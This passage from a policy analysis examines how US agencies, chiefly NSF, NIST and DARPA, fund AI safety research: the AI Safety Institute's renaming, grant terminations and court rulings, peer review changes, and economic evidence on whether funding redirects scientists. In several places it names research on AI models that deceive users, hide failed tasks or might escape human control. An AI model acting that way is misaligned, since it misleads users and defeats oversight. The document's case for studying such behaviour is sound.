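Official terms can change quickly even when Congress does nothing. In the AI Safety Institute's early period, a NIST fact sheet listed safety, bias, interpretability and transparency among the properties the agency was studying how to measure. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

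The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gave the centre new tasks. It would evaluate AI abilities that could threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It would also compare American AI systems with those of adversaries and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The focus on demonstrable risks could be a problem for safety research that tests whether a suspected risk is real.

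People disagreed about how much the AI Safety Institute's new name mattered. Carvao (2025) argued that it marked a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the office would keep developing guidance and testing AI systems for safety. Both accounts seem right, because the office kept testing but changed what it chose to test.

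Of the four projects, the deception study comes closest to fitting the Commerce Department's list. The list mentions "covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' systems, so it doesn't clearly include a study of whether an American model deceives its users. It doesn't mention interpretability or medical software. The battery project would fit better in NIST's research consortium, which began with more than 280 member organisations. In May 2026 NIST added investment in "AI-enabled science" to the consortium's goals and removed "Safety Institute" from its name.

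Some of the research changed with the name. A March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026) lists checking Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points among the tasks from the AI Action Plan. Work on weapons risks has continued with at least one interruption, since the consortium is restarting its group on chemical and biological security. These lists of planned work don't record spending or staff time, so they can't show how much research on any subject the government gained or lost.

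Official terms don't always match the research. NIST is revising its risk framework to remove references to misinformation. Meanwhile, one of the consortium's groups, whose full name begins with "Bias Effects", is looking for "scalable solutions to misinformation" with IARPA, the research agency for US intelligence. NIST can evidently study a subject while preparing to drop it from its official guidance, but a student applying for a fellowship under H.R. 9334 might need the guidance to mention that subject.

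## Who chooses the projects once a law has passed?

Agency staff make most of the choices, under instructions that the White House can change much faster than Congress can. H.R. 9334 would permit NSF to fund fellowships in trustworthy AI, but NSF would still decide how many to offer, who judges the applications and which good proposals to fund. NSF can also cancel grants after awarding them, as it did with more than a thousand in 2025 without any change in the law.

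### From the call to the award

At NSF, programme officers usually draft the calls for proposals and their managers approve them. A call sets the subject, the size and length of the awards, and the evidence applicants must provide. The wording of the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call, for example, suited roboticists.

Outside scientists have less influence at this stage than they used to. In April 2025 NSF closed most of its advisory committees, according to FABBS's *NSF Terminates Grants and Dismantles Advisory Committees* (2025). NSF has also planned to cut the number of calls for proposals by at least half. UIC's *NSF Plans to Boost Staffing, Halve Grant Solicitations* quotes an NSF official who argued that applicants would waste less time working out "which of our pigeonholes they fit into". However, a small field benefits from having its own call, because its proposals then compete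 only with one another.

Reviewers assess the proposals next. NSF used to require at least three outside reviewers for most proposals. Since December 2025 it has required only two reviewers, and sometimes only one has to come from outside NSF, as McKenzie reports in *FYI science policy briefs* (2026). Programme officers no longer have to justify using only two, according to the University of Utah's *Changes to NSF peer review process*. Panels, in which reviewers discuss a batch of proposals together, are now optional, according to *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report* from COSSA, an association of social science organisations.

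These changes should speed up decisions, but they also make the choice of reviewers more important. Suppose one in five possible reviewers understands research on deceptive models. If NSF picked reviewers at random, a proposal would have a 49 per cent chance of reaching at least one of them with three reviewers, and a 36 per cent chance with two. Programme officers don't pick at random, so the actual chance depends largely on whether the officer knows whom to ask.

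The reviewers' ratings are only advice to the programme officer. Suppose 100 proposals arrive, reviewers rate 35 highly, and there is money for 18. The officer could include five safety projects or none, and defend either choice as a balanced portfolio. NSF's *Updates on priorities* (2025) says the agency can also return a proposal because it doesn't match the agency's priorities, even after reviewers have written their reports.

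Political appointees also gained a formal role on 7 August 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order "Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking". It requires each agency to name a senior appointee to review funding announcements, as AERA's *Executive Order Targets Federal Grantmaking, Expands Political Oversight and Termination Authority* (2025) describes. The order also gives appointees a say over awards, makes expert review advisory, and directs agencies to make grants easier to terminate.

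*White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say* (Vergano, 2026) reports that the White House budget office's May 2026 proposal, which NSF has shelved for now, would go further and make the appointees' approval final. An appointee with these powers could also help safety research, for instance by ordering a call for proposals on deceptive models within a month, but a successor could withdraw it just as quickly.

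### What appropriators can add

With each spending bill, the House and Senate Appropriations Committees publish a report that gives agencies more detailed instructions than the bill does. These instructions generally have no legal force unless Congress writes them into the law. *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) concerned a programme for disabled children that the Indian Health Service had funded from a lump sum and then closed. The Supreme Court held that judges could not review the agency's decision to spend the money on something else.

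Committee reports don't bind agencies, but agencies usually follow them because the same committees write next year's budget. Committees therefore have real power over a small programme if their instructions are specific. The Senate's 2026 wording on interpretability named no amount, so NSF could satisfy it by pointing to existing grants. A minimum sum for new grants would be much harder to satisfy that way, and it would bind NSF if it were written into the bill itself.

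### "May", "shall" and a reserved share

The verb in a bill decides how much of this discretion an agency keeps.

| Wording | Example | What the agency could do and still comply |
|---|---|---|
| "May support" | Trustworthy AI fellowships in H.R. 9334 | Offer no fellowships |
| "Shall seek to encourage" | AI in science, also in H.R. 9334 | Run a few workshops and add to existing grants |
| "Shall establish" | Programme for recruiting AI faculty in section 5401 | Run a very small programme |
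| A reserved share | None of the current bills, for safety | Fill the share with work it already funds |

"Shall" binds an agency more strongly than "may", but the agency still needs Congress to provide the money. Courts normally order an agency to act only when the law requires a specific action, so it would be hard to sue NSF for doing too little to encourage AI in science. A deadline and a minimum number of awards would make a "shall" much easier to enforce.

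Reserving a share of funding for a subject protects it from competition with others. A 1993 law, for example, required at least 5 per cent of federal Human Genome Project funding to go to research on the project's ethical and social implications. But the agency still decides which research counts, and a broad definition can remove most of the requirement's effect. If Congress had reserved a tenth of the AI money in NSF's computer science directorate for safety in 2024, the reserved amount would have been $34 million. By the Federation of American Scientists' count, about $27 million already went to robustness, safety and interpretability, so NSF could have complied by adding $7 million. If it had also counted fairness and privacy, it might not have had to add anything.

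Congress could avoid this by reserving money for new awards only, or by setting the share well above current spending. Either way, it would need NSF to publish a list of the projects it counted.

### The review-panel clause in H.R. 9334

H.R. 9334 also requires NSF to ensure that any merit review panel for AI research "integrates perspectives from multiple and diverse research disciplines". The clause lists five: social science, technology ethics, normative ethics (the study of what people ought to do), law and linguistics.

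The list doesn't include AI safety or computer security. NSF could add a safety researcher because the word "including" comes before the list, but it wouldn't have to. For a proposal to test whether models hide their failures, a psychologist or linguist could help judge what counts as a lie, but might not notice that the team had trained its test models in a way that makes the lies unusually easy to find. A lawyer would probably add little to the review of a proposal on the mathematics of interpretability.

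The clause is also weaker than "shall" suggests, because it begins with "As practicable and appropriate". NSF would decide what is practicable, and could reasonably say that with a third fewer staff it can't find an ethicist for every panel. The clause also applies only to panels, and NSF no longer has to hold one. A programme officer could therefore comply fully by collecting two written reviews from computer scientists, which the drafters may not have intended.

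A bill could require safety expertise in about a dozen words, and the clause could refer to reviewers instead of panels. The field is small, though, and would still have trouble supplying enough qualified reviewers. Many people who could judge a proposal on deceptive models work with the applicants, compete with them or have jobs at AI companies, and NSF's conflict-of-interest rules exclude some of them.

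NSF could test whether including a safety specialist on a review panel changes which proposals the panel chooses. Its Office of Metascience, announced in October 2026 to study new ways of reviewing and funding research, could send the same 50 proposals to panels with and without a specialist and compare the results.

### Would another host choose better?

NSF's main strength is that it consults many people. Hundreds of professors can propose their own ideas, students can publish the results, and a programme doesn't usually end because one official leaves. But reviewers tend to judge new work by the standards of older fields. A proposal to study how future models might deceive people can look speculative next to one expected to raise scores on a well-known benchmark by two points.

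DARPA depends much more on individual judgement. A programme manager has to persuade the agency's leaders, rather than a panel of professors from other fields, that a goal is worth pursuing. This suits a subject with few established experts. From 2017 to 2021, for instance, DARPA's Explainable AI programme paid about a dozen teams to work on explaining AI decisions. The weakness is poor continuity, because managers typically stay for three to five years and programmes end on schedule whether or not the field can support itself. AI Forge has a governing council choose the winners, so it is somewhat slower than a single decision-maker would be.

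NIST does much of its research in-house, under the direction of its own scientists and managers. This works well for slow, careful work on measurement and for tests that need confidential access to a company's model, but it trains few students. NIST's leaders also answer to the Commerce Secretary, who redirected the AI Safety Institute in 2025.

The private academy that H.R. 6402 proposes as host could ask a committee of leading safety researchers to choose the projects. But the field is small, so the committee members would know many of the applicants, and the public would have less access to the academy's records than to NSF's.

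Private status might keep appointees out of the choice of grants, but it would not necessarily protect the money. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave nonprofits $20 billion to lend to clean energy projects, under a programme Congress had authorised. The money was already in accounts at Citibank when the agency's new head, Lee Zeldin, froze it and ended the grants. *Divided federal appeals court says Trump administration was wrong* (Phillis, 2026) reports that the full federal appeals court in Washington found the termination improper in August 2026. By then the nonprofits had spent more than a year in court, and they still couldn't use the money immediately because EPA had time to ask the Supreme Court to intervene.

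NSF seems the best of the four for fellowships and open-ended research, provided it writes a dedicated call for proposals and finds suitable reviewers. DARPA is better for a risky idea that needs a quick trial.

### How NSF changed direction in 2025

On 18 April 2025 NSF published a statement of its priorities and said it would end grants that did not fit them, including those on diversity, environmental justice and misinformation. The first round ended about 430 grants worth $328 million, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025). Four weeks later the total had passed 1,400 grants worth more than $1 billion, according to Myers's *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation* (2025).

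Programme officers would normally evaluate a troubled project, and NSF would look for evidence that the project had broken its grant terms. NSF employees told Nextgov/FCW that the new terminations undermined this process. They believed the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting group, was behind the change. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) later confirmed that DOGE had a role in starting the terminations, and reported signs that the White House had also picked out awards to cut. NSF refused to hear appeals, reasoning that it had not accused the researchers of wrongdoing.

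Some of the cancelled grants were about trust in AI. The Rochester Institute of Technology lost one for a tool to detect AI-generated videos and photos. Casey Fiesler, who studies technology ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, lost one on teaching people about AI. She suspected it was cancelled because its abstract contained the word "misinformation", according to Miller and Zimmer (2025). IBJ's *Federal science cuts roil university labs, targeting bird feeder research* mentions another project, which looked at how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information.

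These grants concern trustworthy AI or closely related topics, but none is safety research in the narrow sense. Press coverage of the cuts hasn't highlighted any lost project on interpretability or deceptive models. This is only weak evidence that such work escaped the cuts, because being sure would require classifying every cancelled grant. *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross, 2026) reports that NSF has not updated its public list since June 2025.

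The phrase "trustworthy AI" alone doesn't seem to have been a problem. TRAILS, the institute at the University of Maryland and its partners, awarded another $515,000 to five projects in August 2026, including one that aims to make autonomous drones safer (Ventsias, 2026). Subjects that sound political are at greater risk. A student who studies how chatbots spread false claims about elections would have more reason to worry than one who studies the mathematics inside a model, even though H.R. 9334 might support both.

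A law gives a programme some protection. NSF said it would keep diversity programmes that were "explicitly established in law and prioritized in NSF appropriations language". But NSF can still cancel individual awards within a programme that survives, as it did with some grants under CyberCorps, which Congress wrote into law years ago.

### What the courts decided

Six University of California researchers sued in June 2025. Judge Rita Lin ordered NSF and two other agencies to restore grants they had ended by form letter, and NSF reinstated 114 awards, about 8 per cent of the 1,400 that Myers had counted. NSF kept the original end dates, so the researchers had to ask separately for the lost time. In August another judge declined to order the administration to restore research funding it had cut, according to a *New York Times* headline listed by Currier (2025) in *Ethics, Info, Tech*.

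The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled on the California case in May 2026. It held that the agencies had probably violated the First Amendment by ending grants because of the viewpoints they saw in them. It sent a second set of claims, about whether the agencies had followed proper procedure, to the Court of Federal Claims, according to The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026). On 16 November, the Supreme Court declined to hear the administration's appeal (CBS News, *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*, 2026). This leaves the ruling in force but doesn't extend it to the rest of the country.

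A safety researcher could find this ruling hard to use. If NSF ended a grant because officials disliked the researcher's claim that AI might escape human control, the decision would look like one based on viewpoint. If NSF said only that interpretability was no longer a priority, the researcher would probably have to argue that the agency had violated procedure or breached a contract. The Court of Federal Claims mainly awards money, often after a long wait, and by then the project's doctoral students would have moved to other work.

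Another appeals court made a similar distinction in August 2026. It blocked a mass freeze on environmental and infrastructure grants but said it couldn't force agencies to pay them out (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants*).

Agencies can also interrupt a project without ending it. In April 2026 NSF suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, saying that researchers had not properly disclosed foreign funding. The researchers said they had received none. Ross found that the court had already restored two of the 18 grants. Suspensions don't appear in public grant records.

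### The order on "super intelligence"

The order of 29 September 2026 to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" has had a much smaller effect. It covers websites, reports, letters and other documents that are not laws. The order takes its definition of the new term from the existing legal definition of AI, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. It also gave the President's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. That definition could matter more if Congress adopted it.

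Agencies have followed the order unevenly. On NSF's website, a button labelled "Find funding in SI" runs a search for "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a sponsor of several of the AI bills, has said that Congress won't use the new term for AI in general.

Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds human abilities, so a call for proposals on "super intelligence safety" might put off someone who tests today's chatbots, even though the order's definition would include that work.

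### Should anyone steer research at all?

Many scientists would prefer that governments let researchers choose their own questions. Vannevar Bush, whose 1945 report led to NSF's creation, credited scientific progress to "the free play of free intellects". In 1962 the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi compared science to a group of people solving a jigsaw puzzle. Each person watches what the others have done and looks for the next piece that fits, and a supervisor who tried to direct them would only slow them down. On this view, if Congress reserved money for research on deception by AI models, it might miss a more important danger that people who work with the models every day would spot sooner.

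The recent orders have made this objection more urgent. In *Scientists overwhelmingly against rule change that would give political appointees say*, Kovac (2026) reports that hundreds of thousands of scientists, including Nobel laureates, opposed the plan to give appointees the final say. Tabbye Chavous, who heads the American Educational Research Association, called the August 2025 order "an unprecedented attack on scientific peer review".

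However, every call for proposals influences what researchers study. NSF did this when it chose drug development and education as themes for its AI institutes, and H.R. 9334 would have it steer scientists towards using AI. Companies also influence research through the jobs they offer to students. If Congress did nothing for safety, professors would still choose among topics that someone was willing to fund, and most of that money is for making AI more useful.

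How the government steers research matters more. Researchers are free to pick their methods and reach their own conclusions if the government announces a subject before anyone applies and lets experts choose among the proposals, but not if it cancels an approved grant because of a word in the abstract. A good call for safety proposals would also leave the answer open. A call for studies of how often models deceive their users when nobody is checking would allow a team to report that they rarely do, whereas a call for evidence that American models are safe would reward only one result.

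## Do researchers change direction when funders ask them to?

Researchers do change direction for funding, but usually only slightly, and even a small change can cost more than an ordinary grant provides. The evidence comes mainly from biomedical research. AI researchers can probably switch topics more easily, but that also makes it easier for them to switch back, and AI companies compete with the government for their time. A call for safety proposals is most likely to produce new research if it recruits people whose work is already close to the subject and pays them to learn the rest.

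### The price of a new topic

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of biomedical research in the world, lets scientists propose their own subjects in open competitions. It also publishes targeted calls, which typically set aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Kyle Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to draw a scientist away from familiar work. Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, worked in three steps:

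1. A program compared the text of each call with each scientist's earlier papers. Two texts counted as similar if both made frequent use of terms that are rare elsewhere.
2. Myers recorded who applied. The online appendix by Myers covers about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call. On average, about one pairing in 1,800 led to an application.
3. Myers compared the effect of money with the effect of familiarity. If adding a certain sum to a call attracts as many applicants as bringing its topic a certain distance closer to their work, that sum is the price of the distance.

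Funding calls that offer more money attract more applicants, which lowers each applicant's chance of winning. This can make scientists look less interested in money than they are, so Myers estimated how many competitors each scientist would have expected and adjusted for that number.

Familiarity mattered far more than money. In the raw data summarised by the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1 per cent of scientists closest to a funding call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile of closeness.

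The "elasticity" of science is the percentage change in topic that a 1 per cent rise in expected funding can produce. Myers (2024), in *The Economics of Science*, puts it at about 0.1, so 10 per cent more money produces a change of about 1 per cent. According to an early abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation takes four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is the typical variation in how closely projects resemble their authors' earlier work.

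The appendix to *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) gives an example of such a move. For a team that has just tested Zika vaccines in monkeys, testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be an unusually close next project, while testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be about average in closeness. The team would want roughly four times the expected funding to choose the HIV-like virus over dengue, although most outsiders would hardly notice a change of subject. For a change of 30 per cent, according to the paper, scientists would expect about $4 million, which is more than any of NIH's common types of grant pays.

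The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how much money it would take to redirect AI researchers. NSF's average research grant is $192,400 a year and 18 per cent of proposals succeed, so a proposal has an expected value of about $35,000 a year. If an AI professor behaved like the NIH scientists, a call one standard deviation further from the professor's usual work would need an expected value of about $139,000 a year. NSF could reach that by offering $770,000 a year at the same odds, or $385,000 a year with a 36 per cent chance of winning. A specialist call with few competitors can therefore attract researchers with smaller awards.

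These figures describe an average scientist, but a call for proposals needs only a few dozen applicants. People who already work in related fields will apply for much less money, but they are also the most likely to have done similar work without the call. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme may have funded roboticists who would have done similar work anyway.

### Do the winners really change their work?

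A scientist can apply to a targeted call and then continue the same research as before, so Myers also examined what applicants published afterwards. NIH's system allows a fair comparison between winners and losers. One panel may rate two applications equally, but they then compete for money from different institutes, such as those for cancer and mental health. If one institute has a tighter budget that year, its applicant may lose while the other wins.

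Myers studied about 34,000 grant applications, nearly 5,000 of them to targeted calls, and found that winners published more than comparable applicants who were rejected. The winners of targeted grants also wrote papers closer to the aims of the call. This is good evidence that the money changed the research as well as the proposals.

It is less clear how long the change lasts. In 2019 Myers wrote that it faded after four to five years, which is about when many NIH grants run out. According to the 2024 slides, redirections do persist, but the appendix follows publications for only five years after the funding decision, so it doesn't show what happens later. A programme that needs people to stay in AI safety should probably plan to keep funding them.

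Myers also found that targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost of getting them to switch topics. This benefits the chosen topic, but these scientists would probably have done good work on something else, so some of the gain comes at the expense of other fields.

### What happens when the government restricts a subject?

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Private money could still pay for work on new ones. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) studied what scientists did next.

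The study counted how often later papers cited a set of important stem cell papers from before the policy. It compared US citations with foreign ones, and compared both with citations to early papers on RNA interference, another new area of biology that the policy didn't affect. If US citations to the stem cell papers fell behind on both comparisons, the policy was a likely cause.

US research fell 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level, mostly between 2001 and 2003, and then recovered. Researchers at elite universities made up nearly all of the shortfall, apparently because they found other funding. Those who worked with foreign partners also lost less than other researchers.

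Using private money was awkward even for well-known scientists. The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* reports that Fred Gage of the Salk Institute limited his work on these cells because researchers had to raise funds and set up a separate laboratory with its own staff and equipment.

Citations are an imperfect measure of research. If scientists had avoided citing the famous stem cell papers so that funders wouldn't notice their work, citations could have fallen even if research had not. Furman and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and their basic finding is still plausible. They suggest that researchers are most likely to work around a funder when the subject is exciting, other money is available, and scientists disagree with the policy.

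AI research easily meets the first two conditions. If NSF stopped funding work on more powerful models, for example, many leading professors could find a company to pay for it. A new safety programme would offer funding without restricting other work, so nobody would need to evade it. But researchers who disliked the subject would lose little by ignoring it.

*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) found that US scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues had more trouble getting funding as relations between the countries worsened, and were more likely to change topics. Those who changed topics ended up with slightly more total funding than those who didn't, but the scientists chose whether to switch, so the gap may partly reflect existing differences between the two groups. According to the study, people who leave their specialty find it harder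 to produce valuable ideas, and a new audience may be slow to recognise their work. A safety programme would have to compensate established professors for both disadvantages.

### How lobbying reaches the laboratory

Political pressure can influence which subjects get a call for proposals. Hegde and Sampat (2015), in *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, studied advocacy groups for rare diseases and found that lobbying was associated with more support in Congress. According to NYU Stern, where Hegde works, their data cover 955 diseases between 1998 and 2008 and show an effect on NIH grants.

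Congress exerts much of this influence through "soft earmarks", in which appropriators ask NIH to study a disease without setting aside money for it. NIH often funded research on the diseases Congress mentioned through targeted calls for proposals. NIH staff told Myers that congressional offices often followed up on these requests with phone calls and visits.

NIH can still dilute a request from Congress by adding other topics. When Congress asked for research on the Zika virus, the call for proposals that covered a Zika vaccine also covered many other viruses and drug-resistant bacteria. A request for research on deceptive AI models could similarly become a call for proposals on trustworthy AI in general.

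It is hard to tell how much of the extra money was due to lobbying, because advocates were more active on diseases that caused more harm or offered better scientific opportunities, which NIH might have favoured anyway. Hegde and Sampat measured the funding for each disease with a keyword search, which they checked against NIH's own figures for 33 diseases, but such a search can't distinguish a new project on a disease from an old project whose abstract now mentions it.

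For AI safety, the study mainly suggests that small groups can affect research budgets if they ask for something specific. In their September letter to Senate leaders, the safety groups did not name a specific subject for appropriators to fund.

### Would longer or larger grants help?

Some funders try to change research by giving scientists more freedom. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, supports selected scientists for years at a time, lets them change plans and tolerates early failures. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared Hughes investigators with similarly accomplished scientists funded by NIH, whose grants are shorter and more closely tied to a plan. The study tracked both groups before and after the Hughes appointments and gave more weight to the NIH scientists who most resembled the Hughes investigators.

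The Hughes investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and moved into new lines of research more often. An essay quoted on the blog Nintil puts the increase in breakthrough work at 96 per cent. The investigators also produced more papers that few people cited, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

The comparison is an imperfect guide for Congress. Hughes awards were larger and longer than NIH grants and came with fewer conditions, so it is hard to know which difference mattered. The institute also picks exceptional people, and matching them to other scientists by past achievements may miss the promise that the selectors saw. Even if freedom did cause the changes, the scientists chose their own new directions, so similar awards in AI might produce bolder research without producing more safety research.

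In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), Myers and Tham tried to separate the effects of a grant's size and length. They asked 4,175 US professors to imagine unexpectedly receiving a grant for any research they liked. They randomly varied the size from $100,000 to $2 million and the length from two to ten years. Each professor then chose from a list of five changes the two most important ones the grant would allow.

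| Change | Share of professors who chose it |
|---|---|
| Make ongoing projects bigger | 61% |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% |
| Work faster | 36% |
| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33% |
| Increase accuracy or reliability | 17% |

Larger grants made professors more likely to expand ongoing projects and less likely to start something different. Longer grants encouraged only tenured professors to take more risks. A realistic change of 15 to 30 per cent in a grant's size or length altered the chance of picking a given option by only one or two percentage points.

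The professors also cared much more about a grant's size than its length. On average, they would have given up only about $50,000 of a grant for an extra year to spend it. AI Forge's large one-year awards may therefore appeal to professors more than their short length suggests.

Only 3.3 per cent of the people Myers and Tham emailed completed the survey, though their funding and publications were similar to those of the people who didn't. Professors also may not do what they predict. More importantly, the imaginary grant had no required subject, so the survey can't show how professors would respond to a call on a named topic. It does suggest that bigger or longer grants won't bring many people into safety research unless the call also specifies the subject.

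### New work or new wording?

Nanotechnology is a common example of suspected relabelling. After the United States launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, critics suspected that chemists and materials scientists were using the word "nanotechnology" for work they already did. Some probably were, but a rise in the word's use can't show how many, because new projects would cause the same rise.

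*Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared descriptions of projects funded by the European Union and NIH with the resulting papers. The funders' priorities had clearly changed the projects they supported, but had a more moderate effect on the papers.

Relabelling could explain this gap, since scientists can quickly rewrite a project description. The gap could also arise because projects change as they go along, or because one paper draws on several grants. The study itself attributes the gap to constraints on how scientists produce health knowledge. The gap is a good reason for evaluators to read the papers as well as the grant abstracts, but it doesn't show that applicants misled anyone.

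To test whether an AI safety programme changed what researchers study, an evaluator could collect each applicant's papers from the three years before the call for proposals. Specialists would read the methods and results, with the title, abstract and introduction removed, and decide what each experiment tested. The evaluator would repeat this a few years after the award and compare winners with applicants who narrowly missed out. Scores on safety benchmarks would be a poor substitute for the specialists' judgement, because many of them rise with general capability.

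Suppose NSF issued a call for research on deceptive models and the evaluator found the following:

| Share of papers | Before the call | Three years after the award |
|---|---|---|
| Winners: abstract mentions deception | 10% | 70% |
| Winners: experiments test for deception | 10% | 35% |
| Near-winners: experiments test for deception | 10% | 20% |

The rise is 60 percentage points when measured from the abstracts, but only 25 points when measured from the experiments. The near-winners rose by 10 points without a grant, perhaps because the subject had become popular. The programme's effect was therefore about 15 points, a quarter of the rise measured from the abstracts. If some near-winners found other funding for the projects they proposed to NSF, the effect of funding such work would be larger than 15 points.

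Other signs of a change in direction are harder to fake than an abstract. A team that has moved into safety research will usually build new datasets, write different software, hire people with different skills and cite different papers. It will also have stopped some of its earlier work. If a laboratory says it has moved into safety but has not grown and still publishes as many papers as before on its old subject, the evaluator should look closely at the safety papers.

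Outsiders couldn't do all of this alone because NSF doesn't publish rejected proposals or reviewers' scores. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has proposed evaluation units inside science agencies with access to both, and to publication data. NSF's new Office of Metascience could do this work. It would be easiest to arrange before the first awards, while NSF can still ask applicants for permission to use their data.

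### Does the evidence apply to AI?

Some of the costs Myers measured are much lower in AI. A piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, and a laboratory that studies one disease in mice can't quickly switch to studying another in monkeys. An AI researcher who moves from image classifiers to language models can use the same kinds of chips and much of the same software.

AI researchers have also changed direction quickly. Within about two years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, much of the research on language processing had shifted to large language models. Researchers moved because the new systems worked well, other people were excited about them, and companies were hiring, not in response to a government call.

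Besides getting equipment, researchers who change direction have to learn a new subject and find people who will take their work on it seriously. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023), which studied how high-energy physicists move between topics, found that the effort of learning a new topic also affected their choices. Collaborators became more important the further a physicist moved from their specialty. A computer vision researcher who wants to study deception in language models would probably do better with a partner who has already tested for it.

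The NIH estimate may therefore be too high for AI, but nobody knows by how much. Myers limits the conclusion to "biomedical-like" science. If AI researchers were four times as responsive to money, with an elasticity of 0.4 instead of 0.1, a 30 per cent change in topic would take roughly 75 per cent more funding instead of 300 per cent more. That would raise NSF's average grant from $192,400 to about $337,000 a year. So even if AI researchers change topics much more readily, a grant of the usual size might not lead many of them to change topic by much.

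Competition from companies could raise what agencies must pay to draw AI researchers into safety work. NIH's scientists mostly compared one government grant with another, whereas an AI professor can often compare a grant with a company's research gift, a part-time job or a full-time offer. Students may also avoid topics that employers don't seem to value. But several leading companies have safety teams, so in some areas, such as interpretability, working on a safety grant also improves a student's job prospects. This is less true of independent tests of companies' products.

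Funders' influence also doesn't last as long when topics move fast, because a professor who can move into safety research in six months can leave just as quickly when a more exciting subject comes along. If NSF spent six months writing a call for proposals, gave applicants three months and took another six to choose, the money would arrive 15 months after someone at the agency had the idea. A call about one particular model or attack might be out of date by then, while a call about how to detect deception would probably still be useful.

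Relabelling old work is probably also easier in AI than in medicine. A Zika researcher can't plausibly describe an old project as cancer research, but much ordinary AI work can be described as research on "robustness" or "reliability".

### How to write a call that moves people

Funders can make a call for proposals most useful by asking for experiments that applicants aren't already running. A call for "research on trustworthy AI" lets almost everyone continue their existing work. Most applicants would have to do something new if the call asked them to measure how often AI agents hide failed tasks, test at least three models, and publish the data. The NIST testing awards in H.R. 9334 could support a call like this.

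The subject of a funding call should still be one that a reasonable number of researchers could work on. Computer security researchers already think about adversaries, psychologists know how to design tests for lying, and robustness researchers know how models fail. A call that named these fields and explained what each could contribute would probably attract more good applicants than one written only for existing safety specialists, who are few and mostly don't need persuading to work in the field.

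NSF could also pay for researchers to switch to AI safety. In 2019 Myers knew of no grant meant simply to help scientists change their laboratories' focus. A first stage of six to 12 months could cover a professor's time, a visit to an experienced safety group, computing and a small trial experiment. If the trial went well, a full grant of three or four years could follow. NSF would lose relatively little on researchers who went back to their old subject.

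The study of physicists suggests that requiring a partner with experience in safety research would make it easier for researchers to move from more distant fields. The fellowships in H.R. 9334 come close by requiring fellows to work with AI researchers, but those researchers needn't know anything about safety. Because the field is so small, NSF would have to limit how many teams one specialist could join, or a few people would appear on every proposal.

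Researchers also need to believe that funding for the subject will last. A professor who spends a year learning about deceptive models takes a large risk if the programme might close after two rounds, as Safe Learning-Enabled Systems did. AI Forge's regular calls help, but the topics can change between cycles. A published multi-year schedule, with some of the money reserved for renewals, would be better. Because Congress appropriates money annually, NSF could announce such a schedule but not guarantee it.

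Finally, NSF could ask applicants for one page comparing the proposed project with their last three. They would state which experiments, skills and data are new, and which current work they would reduce to make room. Some would exaggerate, but reviewers could check the answers against published papers, and NSF could ask for the same page again at the end of the grant. Established safety groups would have little new to report, so reviewers shouldn't use the page to rank them against newcomers. NSF could reserve part of the budget for each type of group.

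## Would fellowships produce safety researchers, and soon enough?

Fellowships would probably add some safety researchers, but many might finish training too late to help if AI advances as fast as some forecasters expect. The most careful evaluation of NSF's main student fellowship found small effects on careers and didn't cover what students chose to study. H.R. 9334 would exclude about 60 per cent of those who earn US doctorates in computer science. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, the first new doctoral students it supported would graduate around 2034. Postdocs and students already halfway through their degrees could produce results about five years earlier.

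### What a fellowship changes

Roughly 80 per cent of NSF's graduate fellows finish a doctorate within ten years, compared with 64 per cent of engineering doctoral students nationally. The fellowship doesn't explain the whole gap, because NSF picks students who already look likely to succeed, many of whom would have finished without it.

One way around this selection problem is to compare the fellows with applicants who narrowly missed out. NSF gives some of these an "honorable mention", which is a compliment without money. Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D’Agostino (2021), in *Training across the academy*, followed 3,678 fellows and honorable mentions from 1995 to 2005, and matched the two groups so that they looked alike on paper before the award. They found these differences:

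- Fellows were 2.5 percentage points more likely to complete a doctorate.
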